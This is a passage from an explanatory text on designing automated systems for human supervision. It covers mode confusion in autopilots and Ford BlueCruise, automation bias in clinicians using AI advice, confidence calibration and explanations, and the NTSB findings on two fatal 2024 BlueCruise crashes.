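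Repairing the fault was harder than finding it. Leveson and Palmer had already inspected the design by hand and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its target altitude. When Rushby ran the search on the repaired design, it found a new mismatch. If the pilot set the autopilot to hold the current altitude, the autopilot disarmed capture, but the pilot still expected capture to work when the climb resumed. Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the search found another problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would expect this to cancel the levelling-off, but the aircraft would continue to level off.

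Rushby then made the autopilot ignore that button while the plane was levelling off, and the search found no more mismatches. However, his change also meant that the imagined pilot expected nothing different after pressing the ignored button. A real pilot might still believe the press had worked. Whether the search finds a mismatch therefore depends on what the designer assumes about the user.

He also modelled a forgetful pilot by letting the expectation flip at random. The mismatches disappeared after every pilot action if a light showed whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before touching anything. This supports displaying the current state, but it assumes that the pilot always looks.

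Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilots, and his versions had only 7 to 14 reachable states, while model checkers in other fields routinely handle tens of millions. In a research poster, *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed of the system's state. They found another 23 for which the specification allowed more than one outcome, so two teams could follow it and build systems that behave differently. These counts cover possible problems and do not show how often drivers would encounter them.

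### The same check on a car with two modes

A designer can do a small check by hand. Ford's BlueCruise has a hands-free mode and a hands-required mode, and the driver must watch the road in both. According to the NTSB's description of the system in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the driver must be looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel to start either mode, and the car must be centred between visible lane markings. Hands-free mode works only on mapped highways that Ford calls Blue Zones, at speeds up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph, the car switches itself to hands-required mode. Each mode has its own icon on the instrument panel.

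The invariant is that whenever the driver believes hands may stay off the wheel, the car is in hands-free mode. Suppose a driver thinks "BlueCruise is hands-free until I switch it off".

| Event | Car's mode | Does the driver believe hands may stay off? | Safe match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver starts BlueCruise in a Blue Zone at 75 mph | Hands-free | Yes | Yes |
| Driver accelerates past 80 mph to overtake | Hands-required | Yes | No |
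| Driver notices the new icon or an alert and holds the wheel | Hands-required | No | Yes |
| On another trip, driver starts BlueCruise outside a Blue Zone | Hands-required | Yes | No |

Overtaking involves two of the causes. The accelerator, which normally changes only the speed, also changes the mode, and the car makes that change without the driver's confirmation. The designer must decide what happens when the driver slows to 75 mph again. If hands-free mode returns by itself, the driver may learn to ignore the switch.

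How long the mismatch lasts depends on the alerts. In hands-required mode, the first warning is visual and appears after 15 seconds without steering input, by which time a car at 80 mph has covered about 540 metres. Nold (2023) explains in slides for Ford that the car suppresses hands-off warnings in Blue Zones. A driver with both hands in her lap would therefore get no warning in either mode for the first 15 seconds. But the car may alert the driver sooner when it changes mode. In data from minutes before one of the fatal BlueCruise crashes, two alerts appeared as the car left hands-free mode, and each time the driver applied force to the wheel within two seconds.

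The trip outside a Blue Zone shows how names and displays can create a false belief. Ford's service message *SSM 50831* explains that the panel may read "BlueCruise On" against a background that is not blue during hands-on driving, and that this is normal and needs no repair. In the owners' forum thread *BlueCruise enabled. Keep your hands on the wheel?*, a driver asked how to fix a car that did this. One post can't show how common the confusion is, but the service message suggests Ford expected such questions. A Ford support page also gives the words "Hands-Free" on the display as the sign that BlueCruise is enabled, which makes it easier to think the two terms mean the same thing.

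According to the support page, pressing the brake puts BlueCruise on standby while adaptive cruise control and lane keeping "remain on". This could mean that cruise control is still managing the speed, or only that it is ready to resume. A driver who brakes to take over needs to know which, so this question also belongs in the table.

Some system states affect safety but are unrelated to whether the driver must keep their hands on the wheel. The NTSB found that drivers can use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, and with or without the function that adjusts speed to the posted limit. Above 65 mph, adaptive cruise control by design does not slow for a stationary vehicle even if it detects one, and the owner's manual does not specifically mention this. Together with the two BlueCruise modes, these three differences make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The hands-free and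 hands-required icons show only which mode is active, and each mode covers eight combinations, so any other difference the driver needs to know about requires its own indicator.

### Inspecting a finished car

Van der Ploeg and colleagues designed their method for the authorities that approve vehicles, which receive a finished product and may not have its design documents. The assessors list the car's driving functions, the signals it can give and the inputs it accepts. They record each function's operating limits and draw a diagram of the transitions between functions. They then analyse the messages exchanged at the transitions most likely to confuse drivers and write a test matrix. Each row gives a starting state, an action, the expected final state and some variations to try on the road.

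The BMW's diagram had eight functions, from no assistance to Personal Pilot. The manual describes green lights in the steering wheel rim that show when assisted driving is active. The testers had enabled these lights, but on the road the rim lit up only for takeover requests. An assessor who relied on the manual would have counted a cue that drivers never saw.

On another drive, the car detected roadworks ahead and displayed "Personal Pilot ending soon", with no countdown. The driver took this as an early reminder. When a sound and flashing lights followed, he resumed control promptly, but he had been watching the road, which the mode does not require. Rushby's search could have found this problem only if someone had already suspected that drivers would misread "soon".

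### Repairs, from strongest to weakest

These repairs are ordered below by how much they still require of the user. The order is based on reasoning, and no source here compares all of them in one trial.

Removing a mode is the strongest fix, because users can't confuse a mode that doesn't exist. Sometimes the designer can keep the function and remove only the need to know about it. Leveson and Palmer tried to do this for the autopilot by keeping capture armed until the aircraft reaches its target altitude, so that the pilot can ignore the levelling-off mode. But removing a mode can take away something users value, as it would if Ford gave up hands-free driving.

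When a mode can't be removed, the designer can prevent silent transitions by requiring a deliberate action from the user before the mode changes. BlueCruise could prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel as the car approaches 80 mph, and change mode only after it detects them. The designer would still need a plan for a driver who doesn't respond. The action should also be one that people don't perform for other reasons. The BMW's hands-free mode fails this test because a driver might let go of the wheel to reach for a drink.

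The states should also look and feel different for as long as they last. A lasting difference helps a user who missed the change or has forgotten it, like Rushby's forgetful pilot. Using different words for the two modes is safer than putting "BlueCruise On" on both displays and relying on the colour. On the autopilot, the only sign that the captain could now cancel the stop by accident was that the word "ALT" disappeared from a small window. The warning in Sarter and Woods's glideslope test was also something that disappeared.

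A message or sound announcing the change is the weakest repair, because the user has to notice and understand it at the right moment. The captain in the simulator turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode, too soon to read and act on any message. Announcements are still useful alongside the other repairs, especially when the machine has to change state for reasons the user can't see.

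### When the user's model is a guess

The main weakness of Rushby's method is that nobody can observe a mental model directly. Users also differ, so finding no mismatch for one imagined pilot doesn't rule one out for another. Rushby answers that the method is meant to find bad designs, not to describe any particular person, so a plausible model is enough to expose a problem.

Designers can reduce the guesswork by checking the machine against several mental models. They can base one on the manual and another on the machine that users already know. Rushby suggests, for example, checking a mental model of the Airbus A320 against the A340 to find what a pilot changing aircraft needs to learn. Another model can leave out rarely used features, which users tend to forget. Designers can also use interviews and freeze probes to find users' false beliefs and include them in a model. If even the simplest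 adequate model needs many states, the machine may be too complicated for people to operate reliably. Each new run takes minutes, so the team can repeat the search after every software update that changes a mode.

The method does not cover users who know the right model but can't recall it or have too much else to attend to. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulations of pilots and automation over time. This can help with timing, but simulating the pilots also requires assumptions.

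Learned systems create a different difficulty because they don't have labelled states for every situation that can be put in a table, like the four climb modes of the autopilot in Rushby's example. A neural network that steers from camera images, for instance, has no state labelled "cannot see this motorcyclist".

Designers can still check the ordinary software around the network, which usually has few states, such as who is steering, who is controlling the speed, which protections are on and whether the system is within its operating limits. They model the network as a component that may produce any output at any time, much as Rushby let the pilot's expectation flip at random. The model checker then looks for sequences in which a protection is off while the display shows it as on, or in which the person's belief about who is steering doesn't match the machine's state. With such a mismatch,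 the person and the machine may steer against each other, or neither may steer.

Designers can run the same check on the insulin adviser. They would let the recommended rate take any value and check whether the rate on the screen can ever differ from the rate on the pump. If the screen shows the new rate before the nurse confirms it, the search would find the case where the nurse taps "accept" but never confirms. It would not find a recommendation that is wrong for the patient, because the screen and the pump can match even when the recommended rate is bad.

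## Showing users what the system can and cannot do

A nurse using an AI system that recommends insulin rates has to judge whether each recommendation is right for the patient. To do that, she needs a fair idea of when the system is reliable. She starts to form that idea when she first hears the product's name, and it changes with her training, the messages on the screen and her experience of using the system.

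### Names and advertising

A system's name should make clear which parts of the work the system does and which parts the user does. Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving Capability" is misleading. Kahn and colleagues point out that the marketing suggested the car might need no human intervention, although in 2024 the function was still a form of driver assistance.

Advertisements can also show people misusing the product. In a 2026 Associated Press report published by WDBO, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy criticised carmakers for marketing hands-free systems as safety improvements that let drivers focus elsewhere. At the hearing on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, she played a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed while talking to her children in the back.

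ProPILOT Assist users in Mueller and colleagues' survey were less comfortable leaving the car unsupervised than Autopilot users were. The name may be one reason, since "Assist" sounds more like a helper than "Autopilot" does. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so it is hard to say how much a name matters by itself. A designer can test this by giving several groups the same description of a system under different names and asking each group what the user still has to do.

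Expectations also carry over from other products. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system then trusted other, possibly less capable systems just as much. A nurse who has used a better AI adviser at another hospital may trust the new one as much, whatever it is called.

### Manuals and training

Designers should disclose a system's limits even if few users will read about them. A nurse can't allow for a limit that nobody has told her about, and her hospital needs the same information to decide which patients the system may be used on and what to teach the staff.

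But a manual is a poor way to tell users what a system cannot do. At the BlueCruise hearing, the NTSB's vice chair, Michael Graham, said that some hands-free systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles. According to WDBO, he was concerned that carmakers tell drivers this only in the owner's manual, which many people don't read from cover to cover. Even reading the manual carefully doesn't guarantee that a driver will understand the system, as the TNO team found with BMW's.

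Training reaches people who skip the manual, and it should teach them which situations call for a check. Its effect also has to last through daily use. Suppose a course teaches nurses that one in 100 of an adviser's recommendations is wrong. A nurse who notices only a quarter of the errors will see one in every 400 recommendations. After a few months, her experience gives her good reason to think the course was too pessimistic. People who learn only from experience can go wrong even sooner. Kahn and colleagues report that drivers without prior training may misunderstand or misuse an assistance system after only a few trips.

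### Trained clinicians and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that showed how strongly doctors can rely on a system that has just performed well. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category for how suspicious the image looked. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

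The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81 to 25 per cent among moderately experienced radiologists, with a smaller drop, from 82 to 46 per cent, among the very experienced.

The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but they were simulated, and three wrong in ten is a high error rate, so the figures don't carry over directly to practice. However, clinicians have also accepted errors from real software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease care, cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. This led to unnecessary drug treatment in 10 per cent of cases.

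Newer trials use language models and give doctors more freedom to ignore them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

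Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group given some flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. Using the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants chose to consult it.

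The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant received it. No group worked without AI, so it is also unclear whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Distrust of a system doesn't necessarily protect people either. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, whether or not they considered the AI reliable. A designer could therefore correct users'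 stated opinions of a system without changing how they use it.

Other results are more encouraging. The nurse study contrasts its findings with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and followed right advice more than wrong advice. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field, which may explain the difference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison covered all the notes, so it could have missed a harmful effect confined to the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

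### Limits on the screen

An on-screen message can show a nurse one of the system's limits when it applies, so she does not have to remember it from a manual. The message should change what she believes about this patient at this moment. "Feeding status unknown: check that the feed is running" does this and gives her something to do, whereas "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of every recommendation. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of Google PAIR's design guide, likewise recommends that such messages describe the system's limits as specifically as possible.

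A system can warn users only about problems it detects. Google PAIR calls failures that neither the user nor the system notices "background errors." For these, the screen has to give users enough context to spot the problem themselves. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) divides this task into noticing what the AI showed or left out and then judging whether that was right.

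In one example, Glassman searched Google for how much folate to take daily in pregnancy. Google displayed extracts from two sources, and the recommended doses differed by a factor of ten. The higher dose was only for pregnancies with a higher risk of neural tube defects, but the extract left that out. The disagreement prompted Glassman to open the sources. When she searched for how the chance of having twins varies with the mother's age, two answers on the page agreed because both had taken their figures from the same website. The figures were accurate, but only for women using assisted reproductive technology, and both answers left that out.

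The insulin adviser could make the same kind of mistake by recommending a rate suited to a different patient. Its screen should therefore show the weight, glucose reading and feeding order used for each recommendation, with the time each was entered. The nurse can then see that the feeding order is nine hours old.

Disclaimers have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists statements of a model's goals and limits, disclaimers and extra clicks only as measures that "may" reduce overreliance. Users may also stop noticing a message that appears every hour, as happened with the grey icon on the ward.

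### Confidence and calibration

Many systems display a confidence figure with each output. Its purpose is to make the user check more carefully when the system is more likely to be wrong. For this to work, the figure has to match the system's actual accuracy, a property called calibration. A system is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p*:

*share of correct outputs among those displayed with confidence p = p*

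Suppose the adviser displays "80% confident" with each of ten recommended rates, meaning that the rate has an 80 per cent chance of keeping the patient's glucose within the target range for the next hour. If eight of the ten rates do so, the displayed confidence matches the results. If the adviser had displayed 95 per cent with the same results, it would have been overconfident by 15 percentage points.

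Ten cases are far too few to establish calibration. A system that is right only 60 per cent of the time will get eight or more out of ten right about one time in six. Designers need hundreds of cases at each confidence level, and must repeat the check after every update and at each new hospital, because accuracy may change while the displayed confidence figures stay the same.

Even a well-calibrated figure can mislead the nurse about an individual patient. Suppose sugar solution had contaminated two of the ten blood samples.

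| Blood sample | Cases | Displayed confidence | Correct recommendations | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 80% | 8 | 100% |
| Contaminated | 2 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 10 | 80% | 8 | 80% |

Although the adviser is perfectly calibrated over the ten cases, a nurse with a contaminated sample sees "80% confident" next to a recommendation that is certain to be wrong. Designers can check calibration separately for groups they can identify, such as patients with kidney failure, but not for contaminated samples, which nobody has labelled. The confidence figure also counts a rate that leaves glucose slightly too high the same as one that causes brain damage. Glassman and colleagues make the general point that confidence estimates do not protect users when the AI is confidently wrong.

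Experiments on confidence displays have given mixed results. In an early test, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by their carbohydrate content and flavour. It recognised the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. In one version, participants also saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain. They did no better than participants who saw only the suggestion and explanation.

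A newer trial found a benefit from showing doctors accuracy ratings for an AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of physicians who saw only the recommendations.

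The confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. Because physicians received both kinds of information together, the trial can't show which one helped. The researchers averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so the rating is closer to a second opinion than to ChatGPT's confidence in itself. Other models may spot planted errors more easily than the mistakes language models make naturally, especially mistakes the models share. A green light on a shared mistake could make physicians less careful.

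### Explanations

An explanation should let the user compare the system's reasons with what she knows about the case, but it did not do so in the meal experiment. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its explanation chose the ingredient it recommended 64 per cent of the time and the right one only 8 per cent. Participants without AI found the right ingredient in 49 per cent of the same meals. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom examine each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

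*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If the insulin adviser displays "Rate raised because glucose went from 8 to 19 in one hour", the nurse can check this quickly by repeating the blood sample. Checking a page about how the model weighed 40 variables would take longer than working out a rate by the ward's usual method.

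The format of the advice matters too, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the advice's quality. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases each. Some worked alone. Others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone. The other two formats had no clear effect.

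The ranked list did the most harm when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists adopted its incorrect first diagnosis in 63 per cent of cases when the accompanying explanation was correct and in 80 per cent when it was not. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five looks complete and so discourages people from considering other diagnoses.

They also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find the model's errors, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses when the model showed step-by-step reasoning, and 25 to 31 per cent when it gave almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often with step-by-step reasoning (80 per cent of cases) than with a bare diagnosis (75 per cent) or with its first choice in a list (65 per cent). Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may therefore have come from GPT-4's better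 diagnoses. When the researchers kept only the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning showed no significant advantage, though this removed cases in which the AI's help made a larger difference.

Links to sources have worked better than explanations in some studies. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the explanations in Kim's study did not describe how the sources supported the answer. A link works best if it opens at the relevant passage, as it did in the search about twins, where Glassman found the missing context next to the highlighted figures.

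### Making users think first

If people skim explanations, a designer can make them think before they see the advice. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions, and medicine already uses some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca and colleagues tried three versions, in which participants had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

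When the AI was wrong, participants using these designs chose the ingredient it suggested 48 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27 per cent of those meals instead of 8 per cent, but people without AI still did much better, at 49 per cent. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the forced designs and the simple ones scored almost the same (57 and 56 per cent), so the extra thinking must have led some people to reject good advice.

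Participants rated the forced designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on average for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses between displays by user satisfaction could pick the one that protects patients least.

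The benefit was also uneven when Buçinca and colleagues compared people by "need for cognition", which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, high scorers gave a fully correct answer 2 per cent of the time with the simple designs and 11 per cent with the forced ones. The rise from 3 to 6 per cent among low scorers was not statistically significant. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports a similar pattern among 1,000 students using ChatGPT.

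The method has since failed in at least one clinical task. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people low in need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Forcing also takes time and attention. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can raise users' mental workload and make them perform worse.

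Asking a nurse to estimate the insulin rate every hour would mean 24 estimates a day for each patient, and she might soon type in any number just to see the recommendation. It makes more sense to ask for an estimate only when the adviser recommends an unusually large change. But this leaves wrong recommendations unchecked when they look ordinary, so it can't be the only protection.

### Choosing what to show and checking that it works

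The designer can start with the list of users' false beliefs and, for each one, write down what a user with the correct belief would do differently. If nobody would act differently, the information doesn't need to be on the screen. Where possible, removing the need for the information, as connecting the two pumps would, is better than any message, for reasons discussed under the conflicts between convenience and safety.

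The remaining information belongs where the user will need it. Facts that never change, such as the ages the developers tested, can go in the training and the setup screen, while those that change from hour to hour should appear next to the recommendation. Timing also depends on the user's experience. Google PAIR advises designers to consider how long someone has used a product, because expectations become more ingrained over time, and to allow for time pressure, which leaves people less able to double-check. A new nurse needs to learn what the adviser is for, while one who has used it for a year may mainly need to know what the last update changed.

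For the insulin adviser, part of the plan might look like this:

| What the nurse should know | Where and when to show it | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is only for adults. | In training, and at setup, where she must confirm the patient's age | Ask her to set up an infusion for a 12-year-old. |
| The feeding figure comes from the doctor's order. | Beside each recommendation, with the time of the order | Block the feed in a simulated shift and ask her what the adviser knows about it. |
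| A contaminated sample can produce a dangerous rate. | When glucose jumps, with the last two readings side by side | Plant a false reading and see whether she repeats the sample. |
| High confidence does not rule out a bad reading. | In training, with examples of confident errors, and next to the confidence figure | Plant a wrong rate with 95 per cent confidence among correct ones. |

The checks measure what nurses do because clinicians who distrust an AI may still follow it. Designers should record how often nurses accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones, because a display that only makes people suspicious will reduce the first mistake but increase the second. One comparison group should use the adviser without the new display, and another should work without the adviser. Wrong recommendations should be rare enough that nurses don't start looking for them.

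A small test can easily miss a problem. If all 20 nurses in a trial reject the wrong rate, the true share who would accept it could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The designers should also repeat the test with nurses who have used the adviser for several months. If those nurses follow the wrong rate, rewording the message probably won't be enough, and the designers should look for a change that works even if nobody reads the message.

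## Keeping a supervising user attentive

A driver who knows exactly what her car cannot do can still hit a stopped vehicle because she is looking at a screen. With partial automation, she has to supervise a car that does most of the driving, and in a hands-free version she doesn't have to hold the wheel.

### Why people monitor reliable machines poorly

Attention fades when little happens, as in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, and an empty motorway at night offers little to look at. People also miss more when they expect nothing. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people watched short clips of road scenes. In a 2019 study by Wolfe and colleagues, half the scenes contained a hazard. Younger viewers needed about a quarter of a second to detect hazards with 80 per cent accuracy, and older viewers needed just under half a second. In a 2022 study by Kosovicheva and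 colleagues, only one scene in 100 contained a hazard, and viewers given a brief look missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials. These figures don't carry over directly to driving, but a driver whose car rarely needs help is in a similar position to the viewers who rarely saw a hazard.

Drivers then get used to looking away because it rarely has consequences. When a driver looks at her phone for four seconds on a straight road, the lane is nearly always clear and nothing happens. She may conclude that the car would have coped with a stopped vehicle, although it has never encountered one. In *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a critique of an earlier crash investigation, Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF) points out that people have less incentive to pay attention as automation improves. The institute expects drivers to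 find ways round monitoring, much as people wedge open fire doors.

According to the NTSB, a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues found that some drivers see a hazard but do nothing because they expect the car to react.

Recordings of people driving on real roads show the same tendencies. The NTSB cites studies by Reagan and colleagues (2021 and 2025) in which drivers handled phones and in-car devices more when partial automation was on. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers' glances away from the road became longer, both on average and among the longest glances. Better automation can also make supervision worse. The 2025 study compared two generations of one carmaker's system, and drivers did other things considerably more with the newer one, which could steer for longer without a break.

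These studies measure drivers' behaviour rather than crashes. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and they may choose easy stretches of road where they would have looked away more even without it.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E home to Houston on Interstate 10. BlueCruise was in hands-free mode, and the car's central screen was showing him directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone, and the Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford driver nor his car had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

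The Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the level at which Texas presumes a driver is intoxicated. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped, but concluded that alcohol could have contributed. Police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver.

The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in clear view for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, had seen the Honda and changed lanes in time. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

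The car's data do not support this. BlueCruise had warned him for looking away from the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. The NTSB determined that he failed to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and that his distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause.

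### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3.16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another 2022 Mach-E through roadworks on Interstate 95, again with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and another driver had stopped his Hyundai Elantra behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Both men died, one while standing beside the cars and the other while getting out of his.

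Hospital staff tested the Ford driver's blood about three and a half hours after the crash, and the NTSB used the result to estimate that her blood alcohol at impact was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. Her blood also contained the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but investigators could not tell how recently she had used it. The NTSB attributed the crash to her impairment, her distraction (probably by a phone), and her overreliance on and misuse of BlueCruise. It found that her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise.

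The Elantra could have been in view for about 5 seconds at her speed, or nearly 8 at the speed limit. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and could have hidden them until late. The NTSB lacked the data to settle this, but concluded that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to react.

BlueCruise's driver monitoring system was designed to detect distraction, not drunkenness or fatigue. Ford has a separate function that checks for drowsiness from the way a person steers, so a driver who turns on BlueCruise loses that check just when she has less to keep her awake. Congress told the US Department of Transportation to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring technology against impaired driving in all new cars. NHTSA missed the deadline. The NTSB reports that NHTSA expected to finish analysing public comments by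 November 2026 and had given no date for a proposed rule.

### Why the cars did not brake

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars. The Philadelphia car first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and braking required a 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second, too late for anyone to act on it. The San Antonio car lost most of the equivalent data.

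Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of camera-and-radar systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at night and at highway speed. A system that reacts more readily will also brake for road signs and bridges, and sudden, unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind. Ford said that its balance between missed vehicles and false alarms was consistent with the rest of the industry.

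The safety tests of the time did not cover these conditions either. The US government's rating programme tested automatic braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, tested it at up to about 50 mph. From September 2029, most new US cars will have to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least begin braking at up to 90 mph.

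The NTSB calculated that in San Antonio, a car travelling at 74 mph that braked early enough to stop from 62 mph would still have hit the Honda, but at about 39 mph. The calculation assumes a dry road and hard braking. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 per cent at 74 mph and less than 1 per cent at 39.

In these crashes, similar conditions weakened both the driver's attention and automatic braking. At night on a nearly empty road, drivers don't expect a stopped vehicle, and the car's sensors have difficulty identifying one at speed. Designers often count an attentive driver and automatic braking as separate protections, but multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would make the combination look much safer than it is.

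### Timing a driver's glances

A camera on the Mach-E's steering column estimates where the driver is looking, and the system counts only the windscreen as the road. If the driver looks elsewhere for 5 seconds straight, the car gives an alert, then louder and more insistent ones if she doesn't look back at the road. If she still doesn't, the car slows to about 6 mph or stops. The timer resets whenever the camera detects the driver looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds.

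The NTSB recovered the San Antonio driver's glances for the last 5 seconds before impact:

| Seconds before impact | Where he looked | Length of glance | Ford's timer at the end | Total time away in the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | At least 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
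| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 4.0 s |

He spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the screen, and the timer never came near its limit. The car gave no alert and classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. (One passage of the NTSB report puts his total time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the detailed sequence adds up to 1 second.) Each of his three looks at the screen was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car devices, so a rule that judges each glance separately would have allowed them all.

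A car must do more to earn Euro NCAP's top safety rating. The table compares Euro NCAP's rules, as the NTSB summarises them from a 2025 protocol, with those in the 2022 Ford.

| | Ford | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| What resets the clock | 0.2 seconds looking at the road | 2 seconds looking at the road |
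| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | The car must detect it |

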